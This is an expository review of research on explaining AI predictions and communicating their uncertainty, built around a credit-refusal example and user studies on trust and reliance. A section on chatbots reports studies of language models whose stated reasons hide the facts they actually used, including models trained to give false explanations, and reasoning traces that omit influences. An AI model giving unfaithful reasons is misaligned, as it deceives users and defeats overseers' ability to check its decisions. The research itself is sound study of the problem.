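The two employees who refuse make the same decision that the company's rule would give for the model's 27% estimate, but only by luck. If the set included every outcome with a probability of at least 15%, an applicant with a 16% chance of default would get the same set. These employees would refuse that applicant too, although the company's rule would accept the application.

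The exception is a person who wants to protect themselves against the worst case. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that this person's best strategy is to consider every answer in the set and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. This could suit a doctor who must rule out a deadly disease, but it suits a lender less well, because always avoiding the worst case would mean refusing many people who would have repaid their loans.

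People use prediction sets in different ways. In one image-labelling study that Hullman and colleagues describe, some participants decided on an answer and then checked whether it was in the set, while others read the set first and considered only those answers. Another experiment found that people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. These findings are consistent with the average benefit that Cresswell and colleagues measured, but they make it hard to predict whether sets will help with a different task. An organisation that uses sets should tell its staff how to act on one with more than one answer.

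### When stated confidence is wrong

If a model is overconfident, even a clear number will mislead people unless they learn to correct for it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether 200 online participants could learn to do this. In each of 50 rounds, participants briefly saw moving coloured dots, then saw which colour an AI said had the most dots and how confident it said it was. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately shown whether it was. The dot counts were equal, so participants could do well only by learning what the stated confidence meant.

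The AI was right half the time in every group, but the relation between its confidence and its accuracy differed.

| AI's stated confidence | People's accuracy, rounds 1 to 10 | People's accuracy, rounds 41 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn, and 44% of that group never learned it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

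Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with this formula:

log(odds that the AI is right) = b + w × log(odds the AI states)

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. At first, people typically believed that an AI stating 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. After each round, they adjusted b and w according to how wrong they had been. They were learning much the same correction as Platt scaling, which recalibrates a model by adjusting a constant and a multiplier.

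Companies still need to calibrate their models. In the experiment, participants were shown the right answer within seconds, 50 times in a row, and the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect learner could have scored 97%. The phone employee waits months for feedback and gets none on refused applicants, while the applicant sees only one prediction and has no chance to learn.

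Accurate confidence estimates may also fail to change what people do. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with an AI's help. The AI's confidence didn't strongly predict whether they switched to its answer, though the quality of its explanation affected whether they did. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports better decisions when the researchers adjusted calibrated probabilities using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities and weigh losses against gains. But an adjusted figure is no longer the model's actual estimate. If the model estimates 27%, showing an employee 35% so that they respond as they should to 27% might improve their decisions, but it would mislead a regulator or an applicant who took the figure literally.

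### Confidence that suits the person's own judgement

People who use a model often have information that isn't in its data. As Hullman and colleagues point out, a probability that is accurate given the model's data may then be wrong given everything the person knows. People therefore have to combine the model's confidence with their own, and they can do this badly even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

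Suppose half the applicants with a 27% prediction seem risky to the phone employee. If 18% of these applicants would default, and 36% of the others would, the 27% is correct on average. A sensible employee would be more inclined to refuse the applicants who seem risky, but these are the ones the company should accept, because 18% is below its threshold. The employee's impression contains useful information, but among people with this prediction, those who seem risky are less likely to default.

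In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model's confidence values aligned if an outcome never becomes less likely as both the model and the person become more confident in it. They proved that without alignment, a person who sensibly gives more weight to higher confidence may be unable to reach the best decisions. They also found confidence values that weren't aligned in data from people who had worked with AI advice on tasks such as recognising sarcasm.

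*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) then tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, the game picked a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the picked card and stated their confidence. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in the first three groups, but the researchers controlled which cards people saw so that their confidence was better aligned with the AI's in some groups than in others.

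The researchers compared people's final guesses with the colour that was more common in the pile, so bad luck did not count as a mistake. Among people whose first guess was wrong by this standard, those in the better-aligned groups corrected it at a rate at least 15 percentage points higher. Some of this difference may come from the cards, because the groups saw different selections.

A fourth group is a fairer test of what a developer could do. Its members saw cards selected in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities to be accurate at each level of people's own confidence. This reduced the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12, but people's guesses improved by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this improvement was strong when people's first guess was right and weak when it was wrong. Corvelo Benz and Gomez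 Rodriguez expect a finer adjustment to help more.

That adjustment requires records of people's own confidence, which came from 302 of the participants. The phone company would have to ask its employees to judge each applicant before showing them the 27%, then wait for the outcomes. It would have to repeat this if their judgement changed, and using the AI may itself change it. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that an AI's stated confidence can shift people's confidence in themselves. In that experiment, people whose self-confidence poorly matched their accuracy tended to make less accurate final decisions with the AI.

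## Using explanations and uncertainty together

Bhatt and colleagues propose uncertainty estimates as a second form of transparency to complement explanations. They argue that an explanation shows which facts drove a prediction, but not whether the model has learned enough about similar cases to make it. Someone can therefore know exactly why a model predicts a 27% chance of default and still not know whether to believe the figure.

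The two ensembles described earlier for the phone applicant illustrate this. In one, five models give predictions between 26% and 28%. In the other, the predictions range from 9% to 46%. Suppose all the models agree about the other three groups of applicants. Both ensembles average 27%, so the average prediction has the same Shapley values in each, 13.6 points for the missed payment and 6.6 for the high debt. A counterfactual letter would also be the same. Only an uncertainty estimate would show that the second prediction is much less certain. But the applicant also needs an explanation, because 27% alone, however reliable, gives them nothing to check or change.

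Bhatt and colleagues add that a model has to be well calibrated before its uncertainty can count as transparency, because a miscalibrated estimate gives people false information. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, then showed them advice from a simulated AI with a label of high, medium or low confidence. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles where right advice had high confidence or wrong advice had low confidence, but by only 2 points where right advice had low confidence or wrong advice had high confidence. A real model would probably help less than the good labels did, because even a calibrated model is sometimes confident and wrong.

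Explanations have to be faithful to the model, much as probabilities have to be calibrated. If a company adds a miscalibrated probability to an unfaithful explanation, both are misleading.

### What each audience learns

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate their argument with a breast cancer prediction model that is used by doctors, patients and a board that reviews doctors' decisions. The phone company has similar audiences. The table compares four things the company could disclose about the refused applicant, using the prediction set with a 5% error rate.

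| Disclosure | What the applicant learns | What the employee learns | What the regulator learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard: 3 points, 26.9% risk | Both facts count, and removing either one reverses the refusal | Which facts to check, and what the card ignores | The rule for every applicant | Whether the 26.9% is accurate |
| Shapley values: 13.6 and 6.6 points | The missed payment moved the prediction further from the average | Which record to check first | Little from one case | What to change, and how reliable the prediction is |
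| Counterfactual: a contract if debts were at most twice monthly income | One way to get a contract | The debt figure affects the decision | Little from one case | Other ways to get a contract, and how reliable the prediction is |
| Prediction set: "repays or defaults" | The company can't rule out either outcome | The case is doubtful | How often such sets are right, if the company records outcomes | Reasons, what to change, and which outcome is likelier |

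The scorecard provides the most because it is the model itself. A company that uses one only has to add evidence that its probabilities are accurate. A company with a black box has to put together the same information from several sources, and it doesn't need all of them for every audience. Its letter to the applicant could leave out the Shapley values, which don't show what to change:

"Of every 100 applicants with a missed payment in the last year and debts above twice their monthly income, we expect 27 not to pay. We refuse applicants when this figure is above 20. If your debts were no more than twice your monthly income, the figure would be 12 and we would offer you a contract. Please tell us if our record of a missed payment is wrong."

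The employee needs to know which entry to check and how close the prediction is to the 20% threshold, which the prediction set doesn't show. The regulator still needs totals across many applicants.

### Confidence scores compared with explanations

Explanations and uncertainty estimates give people different information, but having both doesn't guarantee better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested each separately. Participants predicted, with a model's help, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. On their own, people were right about 65% of the time, and the model was right about 75%.

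The test of confidence scores had 72 participants, nine in each condition. Those who saw the model's confidence score were more willing to follow the model when the score was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%, as an organisation would want. In the test of explanations, nine people saw how much each fact contributed to the prediction, but this did not help them judge when to trust the model.

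Neither confidence scores nor explanations improved the accuracy of people's final decisions. The cases the model was uncertain about were also hard for people, so people had no better answer to use instead. If the model and the person each have a 55% chance of being right, the person's accuracy doesn't improve when they correctly distrust the model.

The result for explanations is less reliable than the result for confidence, because a group of nine is too small to detect anything but a very large effect. However, later research has mostly found similar results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations but did not improve performance beyond what confidence estimates alone achieved. In another experiment, explanations helped people accept correct recommendations but did not help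 them reject incorrect ones.

In the test reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing its answer and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation, but the explanation significantly increased their confidence.

The evidence for confidence scores is somewhat more favourable. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which medical diagnoses were more accurate with an AI that showed its confidence than with one that didn't.

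### Adding an explanation to a certainty score

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested the combination more directly with 208 non-experts. Participants saw eight factual claims, each with a language model's verdict (true or false) and the model's certainty as a percentage. Some saw only this, while others also read the model's reasons for the verdict, or an account of which passages in its sources had made it more or less certain. Everyone could open the two source documents. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

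| | Certainty only | With reasons for the verdict | With reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the source documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong, but they made people less likely to open all the sources. Some participants said the explanations helped them spot errors in the model's logic, but one who read the reasons for the uncertainty sometimes found the AI "very contradictory and confused".

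The experiment doesn't show whether accurate uncertainty estimates would help. Warren and colleagues balanced the claims so that the verdicts were right equally often at high and low certainty. The certainty percentage therefore didn't indicate which verdicts were right, but people still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

The percentage was also easy to misread. The model judged one claim about windmills to be false "with 31% certainty". That score came from entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. A non-expert would have no reason to suspect this and could easily take the score as the probability that the claim was false, in which case the model should have called the claim true.

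### Explaining what makes a model uncertain

The uncertainty explanations in that study were in words, but an explanation can also identify the features that make a prediction uncertain. The best-known method, CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), comes from Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*. An ordinary counterfactual shows a small change that would reverse the decision. CLUE instead looks for a small change that would make the model more certain. It minimises:

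H(x′) + d(x′, x)

Here x is the real case, x′ is the altered case, H is the model's uncertainty about x′, and d measures how much x and x′ differ. If the program changed x directly, it could reach low uncertainty through an unrealistic input, such as a handwritten digit with random specks. CLUE therefore uses a second neural network, trained to produce realistic cases from a short code. The program searches for the best code and shows the person how the resulting case differs from the real one.

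For the phone applicant, uncertainty measured as variance is 0.197. It falls to 0.106 without the high debt and to 0.065 without the missed payment, so a search of this kind would probably pick the missed payment. Removing the missed payment would also reverse the refusal, but a change that reduces uncertainty won't always help the applicant. A model can become more certain about someone with a 50% risk if their risk rises to 90%, so an applicant who took an explanation of uncertainty as advice could make their position worse.

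Antorán and colleagues recommend explaining the prediction when the model is confident and explaining the uncertainty when it isn't, because chance factors in training, such as a network's random starting point, disproportionately affect explanations of uncertain predictions. This makes sense for a data scientist, who can use an explanation of the uncertainty to find groups with too few records. It would not be enough for the phone applicant, who needs the reasons for a refusal whether or not the model was confident.

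In a user study of CLUE, participants saw one case the model was uncertain about and a similar one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third case. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had generated the case the model was certain about. Accuracy was 62% when a person had chosen that case, 62% when the researchers had picked it at random, and 53% when it came from a simpler method that follows the slope of the uncertainty.

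CLUE did much better than the alternatives, but the participants were machine-learning graduate students, ten for each method, and the test measured whether they could predict the model's uncertainty, not whether they made better decisions. Non-experts might struggle with the format. In one example question, the uncertain and certain cases differ in race, number of prior convictions and whether the person had reoffended before, so a reader can't tell which of the three matters.

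Later versions address some of these limits. *δ-CLUE* (2021) produces several different changes, rather than just one, that would reduce the uncertainty. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a summary across many cases, which would suit an auditor better than an applicant.

Another approach divides the uncertainty among the features of the real case, so nobody has to interpret an invented case. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, train a network to compress each patient's data and then reconstruct it. If the network reconstructs a feature badly, that feature probably looks unlike the training data. The method multiplies each feature's reconstruction error by the feature's importance to the prediction, then adds up the results to get the uncertainty score.

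In their example, a model wrongly predicts lung cancer for a 71-year-old man. The uncertainty score is 0.916, and smoking accounts for 0.48 of it, more than any other feature listed. An oncologist who saw this said doctors needed to know how much the man smoked, not just whether he did. The explanation led to a specific question whose answer could improve the prediction. But the score isn't a probability, so 0.916 doesn't mean a 92% chance of error. To meet Bhatt and colleagues' condition, a developer would have to convert the score into a probability and check its calibration.

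### Uncertainty about the explanation

An explanation can be uncertain too. LIME and KernelSHAP rely on samples of altered cases, so their numbers can change from one run to the next. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) presents Bayesian versions of both methods that give a range for each feature's importance. The ranges also help an analyst decide how many altered cases to use. If the ranges for the missed payment and the debt overlapped heavily, the phone company would have no good reason to tell the applicant that one mattered more than the other.

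A narrow range shows only that the method has measured the model precisely. The phone company can calculate its network's Shapley values exactly, so they have no sampling error, but they may still depend on which model the company happened to train. In the ensemble whose predictions range from 9% to 46%, the Shapley value for the missed payment ranges from 3.5 to 24.2 points, and the value for high debt from 0.1 to 13.4. Reporting only the averages, 13.6 and 6.6 points, would hide this variation.

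Suppose a network's raw output for the applicant is 35% and the company's calibration corrects it to 27%. Shapley values for the raw output would then explain a figure the company doesn't use. Methods called calibrated explanations avoid this by explaining the corrected probability, and they can also report a range for each feature's contribution.

### Interpretable models with ranges

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation method, so the company can put the uncertainty next to the rule itself. With records on 1,000 past customers, the phone company's original table would have roughly these 95% ranges:

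| Facts about the applicant | Past customers | Predicted chance of default | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and high debt | 80 | 27% | 17% to 37% |
| Missed payment only | 120 | 12% | 6% to 18% |
| High debt only | 320 | 7% | 4% to 10% |
| Neither | 480 | 2% | 1% to 3% |

Only the top range includes the 20% threshold, so more data could easily overturn only the refusals. A regulator could cite this table when asking for the test described earlier, in which the company accepts some applicants it would otherwise refuse.

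Additive models can have ranges too. An explainable boosting machine averages curves from different samples of the data, and the spread of those curves can be shown as an error bar at each point. People with unusual incomes or debts would then see wider bars where the model had little data. These bars show only epistemic uncertainty, so they could be very narrow around a 27% prediction even though the outcome is still uncertain.

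### Two studies of trust

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a visual explanation of uncertainty helps people trust the right model. The study asked 196 people to imagine choosing software that recognises handwritten digits. Of these, 96 saw only accuracy figures, while the other 100 also saw maps of two models with equal accuracy. Each dot on a map represented an image, and its colour showed whether the model was certain about it. Participants could also see examples of the images.

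People trusted the less uncertain model more. On a scale from 1 (most trust) to 6 (least trust), they rated it 2.9 on average and the other model 3.5. Newen and colleagues conclude that the maps support trust calibration. Participants had some reason to prefer the less uncertain model, because the images it marked as uncertain were badly written. But when they explained their choice, 36 said they had looked at the amount of uncertainty and 29 at whether the labels made sense. The first group might have trusted an overconfident model just as much, since its map would also have shown little uncertainty.

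The maps did not make people more satisfied with the explanation or more trusting of it than accuracy figures alone did. Newen and colleagues report a significant difference in mistrust, but its p-value of 0.07 is above their own cut-off of 0.05. Some participants found the map's background colours confusing. The study measured only ratings, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have relied on the right predictions.

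The August 2026 study by Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring decisions. Five medical experts looked at nine images of blood cells, each with a model's classification and an uncertainty score, and rated how much they agreed with the model. They then saw which parts of the image had caused the uncertainty and said whether this changed their confidence. The model misclassified six of the nine images, and the experts agreed with it in 12 of their 30 responses (40%) to those six.

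Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent over-reliance. But three of the six wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, so the score was misleading in half of the 30 responses. No group worked without scores, so the scores may have reduced over-reliance, increased it or made no difference.

The sample is also far too small for a reliable percentage. Even if all 30 responses were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 25% and 58%, and they weren't independent because they came from five people looking at the same six images. One expert who agreed with the model every time would account for half of the 12.

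The explanations tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct classifications and lower it in wrong ones with high uncertainty scores. For wrong classifications with low uncertainty scores, the results were mixed. In four of the 15 responses, the explanation made the expert more confident in the wrong answer. In each case, the expert said this was because the model's sources of uncertainty matched their own.

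### The case against combining them

Each addition gives people more to read, and the apartment-price experiments suggest that extra information can distract people from obvious errors. People may also use it in place of better information. In Warren and colleagues' study, people who read explanations were less likely to open all the sources. An employee with a minute for each customer might study a chart of Shapley values instead of checking the missed payment.

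Explanations and uncertainty estimates can also appear to conflict. A letter could tell the phone applicant that the missed payment mattered most, that paying off debt would reverse the decision, and that the model's estimate doesn't rule out repayment. All three statements are true, but they answer different questions, and most applicants would not know which one to act on. If the letter also gave the 73% chance of repayment, the refusal could look like a mistake unless the company explained its threshold.

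The most serious risk is that a high confidence score makes a poor explanation more believable, or that a poor explanation makes the score more believable. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model's output. Fregosi and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept wrong advice when the AI expressed high confidence. If a system provides both, a wrong prediction could come with a plausible explanation and a high confidence score.

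This can happen even if every figure is sound. Suppose the phone company has 100,000 records, which narrow the likely default rate to between 26% and 28%, and that its Shapley values are exact and its counterfactual is true. If the missed payment is the bank's mistake, the refusal is still wrong, and the precision may make the employee less likely to question it.

These objections are strongest against showing everything to everyone at once. A company can give each audience only what it needs and provide the rest on request. It can also ask people to make their own judgement first. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which requiring people to think before deciding reduced over-reliance on AI.

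A company may also do better to show people the evidence behind a prediction. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study reported using the source documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information, compared with 52% for the AI's explanation and 31% for its certainty. For the phone applicant, the equivalent evidence is the payment record, with the date, the amount and the name of the bank that reported it.

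## Chatbots that explain themselves and state their confidence

Suppose the refused applicant asks the phone company's chatbot for the reasons. The chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It can write a polite paragraph of reasons within seconds, which no interpretable model can do.

If the company lets the language model decide on applications, the same system produces both the decision and the explanation, whereas LIME and SHAP examine a model from outside. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that researchers developed the older methods to help people trust specialised systems that were reliable but opaque. Language models readily explain themselves in everyday words, but nothing guarantees that the answer is right or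 that the explanation matches how the model reached it, so the risk now is that people trust them too easily.

### How a written reason can differ from the real one

When someone asks a language model to justify an answer it has already given, the model predicts text that fits the request. This process doesn't require it to check which facts affected the answer. Many newer models also write intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the answer. The model uses the trace as input when it writes the answer, so the trace can influence the result, but it may still leave out something that affected it.

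For example, suppose the phone company's language model sees each applicant's postcode as well as the two facts about payments and debts. It might refuse someone because of their postcode but write that the reason was the missed payment. The applicant did miss a payment, so the explanation looks sound. To detect the problem, the company would have to submit the same application with a different postcode. If the decision changed and the written reasons never mentioned postcodes, the explanation would be unfaithful.

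*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model's stated reasons can leave out every fact it used to decide. The team trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each copy learned a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. Some copies also learned to state their true rule, while others learned to give confident reasons that named none of the facts in it. The copies that gave false reasons still followed their hidden rules on more than 95% of test cases. Copies that weren't trained to explain themselves mostly gave empty or invented reasons when asked.

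When the model's stated reasons were true, asking the model predicted its decisions at least as well as any tool for inspecting the network. When the reasons were false or missing, the best tools improved the predictions by only 3 to 5 percentage points, which shows how hard false reasons are to see through. The researchers planted the false reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models give them.

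There is evidence of unfaithful reasoning in ordinary models too. Palod and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and others, 2025), along with work suggesting that a trace can lead to a correct answer without making sense to a reader. Traces can still affect a model's answers. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave several models the same trace for medical calculations, after removing any statement of the answer. Agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%. They also converged on wrong answers, so a trace can steer a model without being correct. This doesn't prove that the model that wrote the trace relied on everything in it.

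### The false-trust experiment

Palod and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. They earned a fixed payment plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

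The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw the full reasoning trace. A third saw a summary of the trace, which is what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic typically show their users. The fourth saw a different model's argument that the answer was right, and the fifth saw that model's arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | False trust |
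|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of the answers people accepted that were actually wrong. Someone who accepted everything would score 50%.

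Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, and that only showing arguments both for and against an answer reduces it. Their figures don't support this. False trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with none. Compared with seeing the answer alone, seeing the trace led people to accept many more right answers and about the same number of wrong ones. The result for one-sided arguments fits the conclusion better, because they increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

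People who saw arguments both for and against an answer were the best at rejecting wrong answers, but they still accepted almost half of them. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so this group's advantage of 7 percentage points over the answer-only group could easily be due to chance. No group got much more than 60% of its judgements right, and guessing would have got 50%. The experiment gives some reason to try two-sided explanations, and stronger reason to doubt that any written explanation lets people reliably spot errors they couldn't find themselves.

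The results also depended on what people already knew. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might work it out with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Each cell below gives the share of correct judgements, followed by false trust.

| What people saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
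| Reasoning trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

Explanations did not improve accuracy for people who knew the solution. Two-sided arguments worked best for people who thought they might solve the problem, and the full trace did slightly better for those who couldn't. Each cell contains few judgements because those of only 25 people were split three ways, so the ranking within a column means little. The difference between the columns is more believable because it appears in most rows. A customer asking a chatbot about unfamiliar credit rules would fall in the right-hand column.

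### What people find helpful

Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. Yet the one-sided arguments came from a model that had played no part in producing the answer, so they could not describe how the AI reached it. The traces were at least written by the answering model while it was reaching its answer.

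Finding an explanation helpful was also a poor sign that the answer was right. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Confusing explanations may make people more cautious.

In a study that Pal and colleagues reported in January 2026, fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated four kinds of trace for medical calculations. They tended to prefer traces that led different models to the same answer, and this agreement predicted their ratings better than the accuracy of the answers did. Overall, they ranked highest the kind that two models wrote together, with a third model choosing the least surprising of the proposed sentences at each step.

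That method may produce text that merely reads smoothly. The link between agreement and ratings is tentative because it rests on only four kinds of trace. None of the raters was a typical member of the public, and many lacked the medical knowledge to do the calculations, so they were rating how clear the reasoning seemed. A company that chose its chatbot's explanations by customer ratings could have the same problem.

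### Three ways to get a confidence figure

A person could ask how likely an answer is to be right instead of judging it by its explanation. A developer can get an estimate of that likelihood from a language model in several ways.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a chatbot's confidence. Before a model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token it could write. For a multiple-choice question, the developer reads the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescales them to add up to 100%. If they are 60%, 15%, 3% and 2%, with the other 20% spread over other tokens, the model's confidence in A is 60/80, or 75%. Open questions are harder because a model can word the same answer in many ways, and the probability is divided among them. One solution is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true".

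The developer can also prompt the model to state its confidence, such as "80%", and use that as the estimate. Anyone with access to a chatbot can do this. But the stated figure is itself generated text, and research cited in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found it less accurate than reading the probabilities directly. Prompting the model to reason step by step first makes the figure more accurate.

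The developer can also ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If eight answers out of ten have the same meaning, the confidence is 80%. This needs no access to the model's internal figures, but asking ten times takes ten times as much computing. It works well when a model is making things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that a leading open model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different dates, all wrong. Repetition won't expose a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, just as the models in an ensemble can agree and all be wrong.

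### How well the figures separate right from wrong

As with a credit model, a chatbot's confidence figures can be calibrated and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) therefore focuses on discrimination, measured by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

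In the reviewed studies from 2024 and 2025, the figure is usually between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. A method based on agreement among repeated answers averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and a smaller model scored 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold every answer below a certain confidence level. It would then lose 52% of its right answers, giving only 36 of the 75 it has for every 100 questions. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28%. The loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC is 0.95 or above, and no method they found reaches that level on questions that depend on knowledge.

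These measurements predate the models of late 2026, which make fewer mistakes but don't necessarily give better warnings when they may be wrong. Yona and colleagues argue that most of the progress on factual questions has come from models storing more facts, not from models getting better at identifying what they can't answer correctly. Some of the studies they cite found that reasoning models express their confidence better, while others found that longer reasoning produces more false statements and makes models less likely to decline a question. A company that wants to show customers a confidence figure from a current model should test that figure on questions its own customers ask, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

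### What readers pick up

Most people never see a confidence figure and have to judge an answer from the chatbot's wording. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much information about the model's confidence is lost this way, in two experiments using three models from 2024 or earlier. In the first, 122 people read questions and a model's answers with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' own token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

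In the second experiment, with 179 other people, the explanations varied in length and began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People gave lower estimates when the phrase expressed doubt. They gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the phrase.

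Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. People's estimates were much closer to the truth for these responses. This only simulates an honest chatbot, but it suggests that the model had useful information about its own errors that its usual prose didn't convey. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, probably because they knew too little to find better ones.

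### Expressions of doubt

Small differences in how a chatbot words its confidence can greatly change how often people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began with the neutral "I would answer it's", but only 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's". A chatbot that adds "pretty sure" to reassure someone may therefore make them less likely to rely on the answer.

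In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make better decisions when an AI expresses doubt. In a preregistered experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most could see answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong, and everyone could search the internet. For some people, half of the AI's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while for others the doubt was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

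First-person doubt reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised people's accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal doubt also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. Participants' comments suggest this is because people who saw first-person doubt more often attributed it to the AI's limitations, while people who saw impersonal doubt more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting sources. People who saw first-person doubt were also less willing to use the system again, which may discourage companies from adopting the wording.

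Kim and colleagues added the doubt at random, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong. It helped because the AI was so unreliable that any extra caution improved accuracy. People who had no AI did best, with 74.2% correct. On questions the AI got wrong, they were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who saw its answers without any doubt. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same random doubt could easily make people less accurate.

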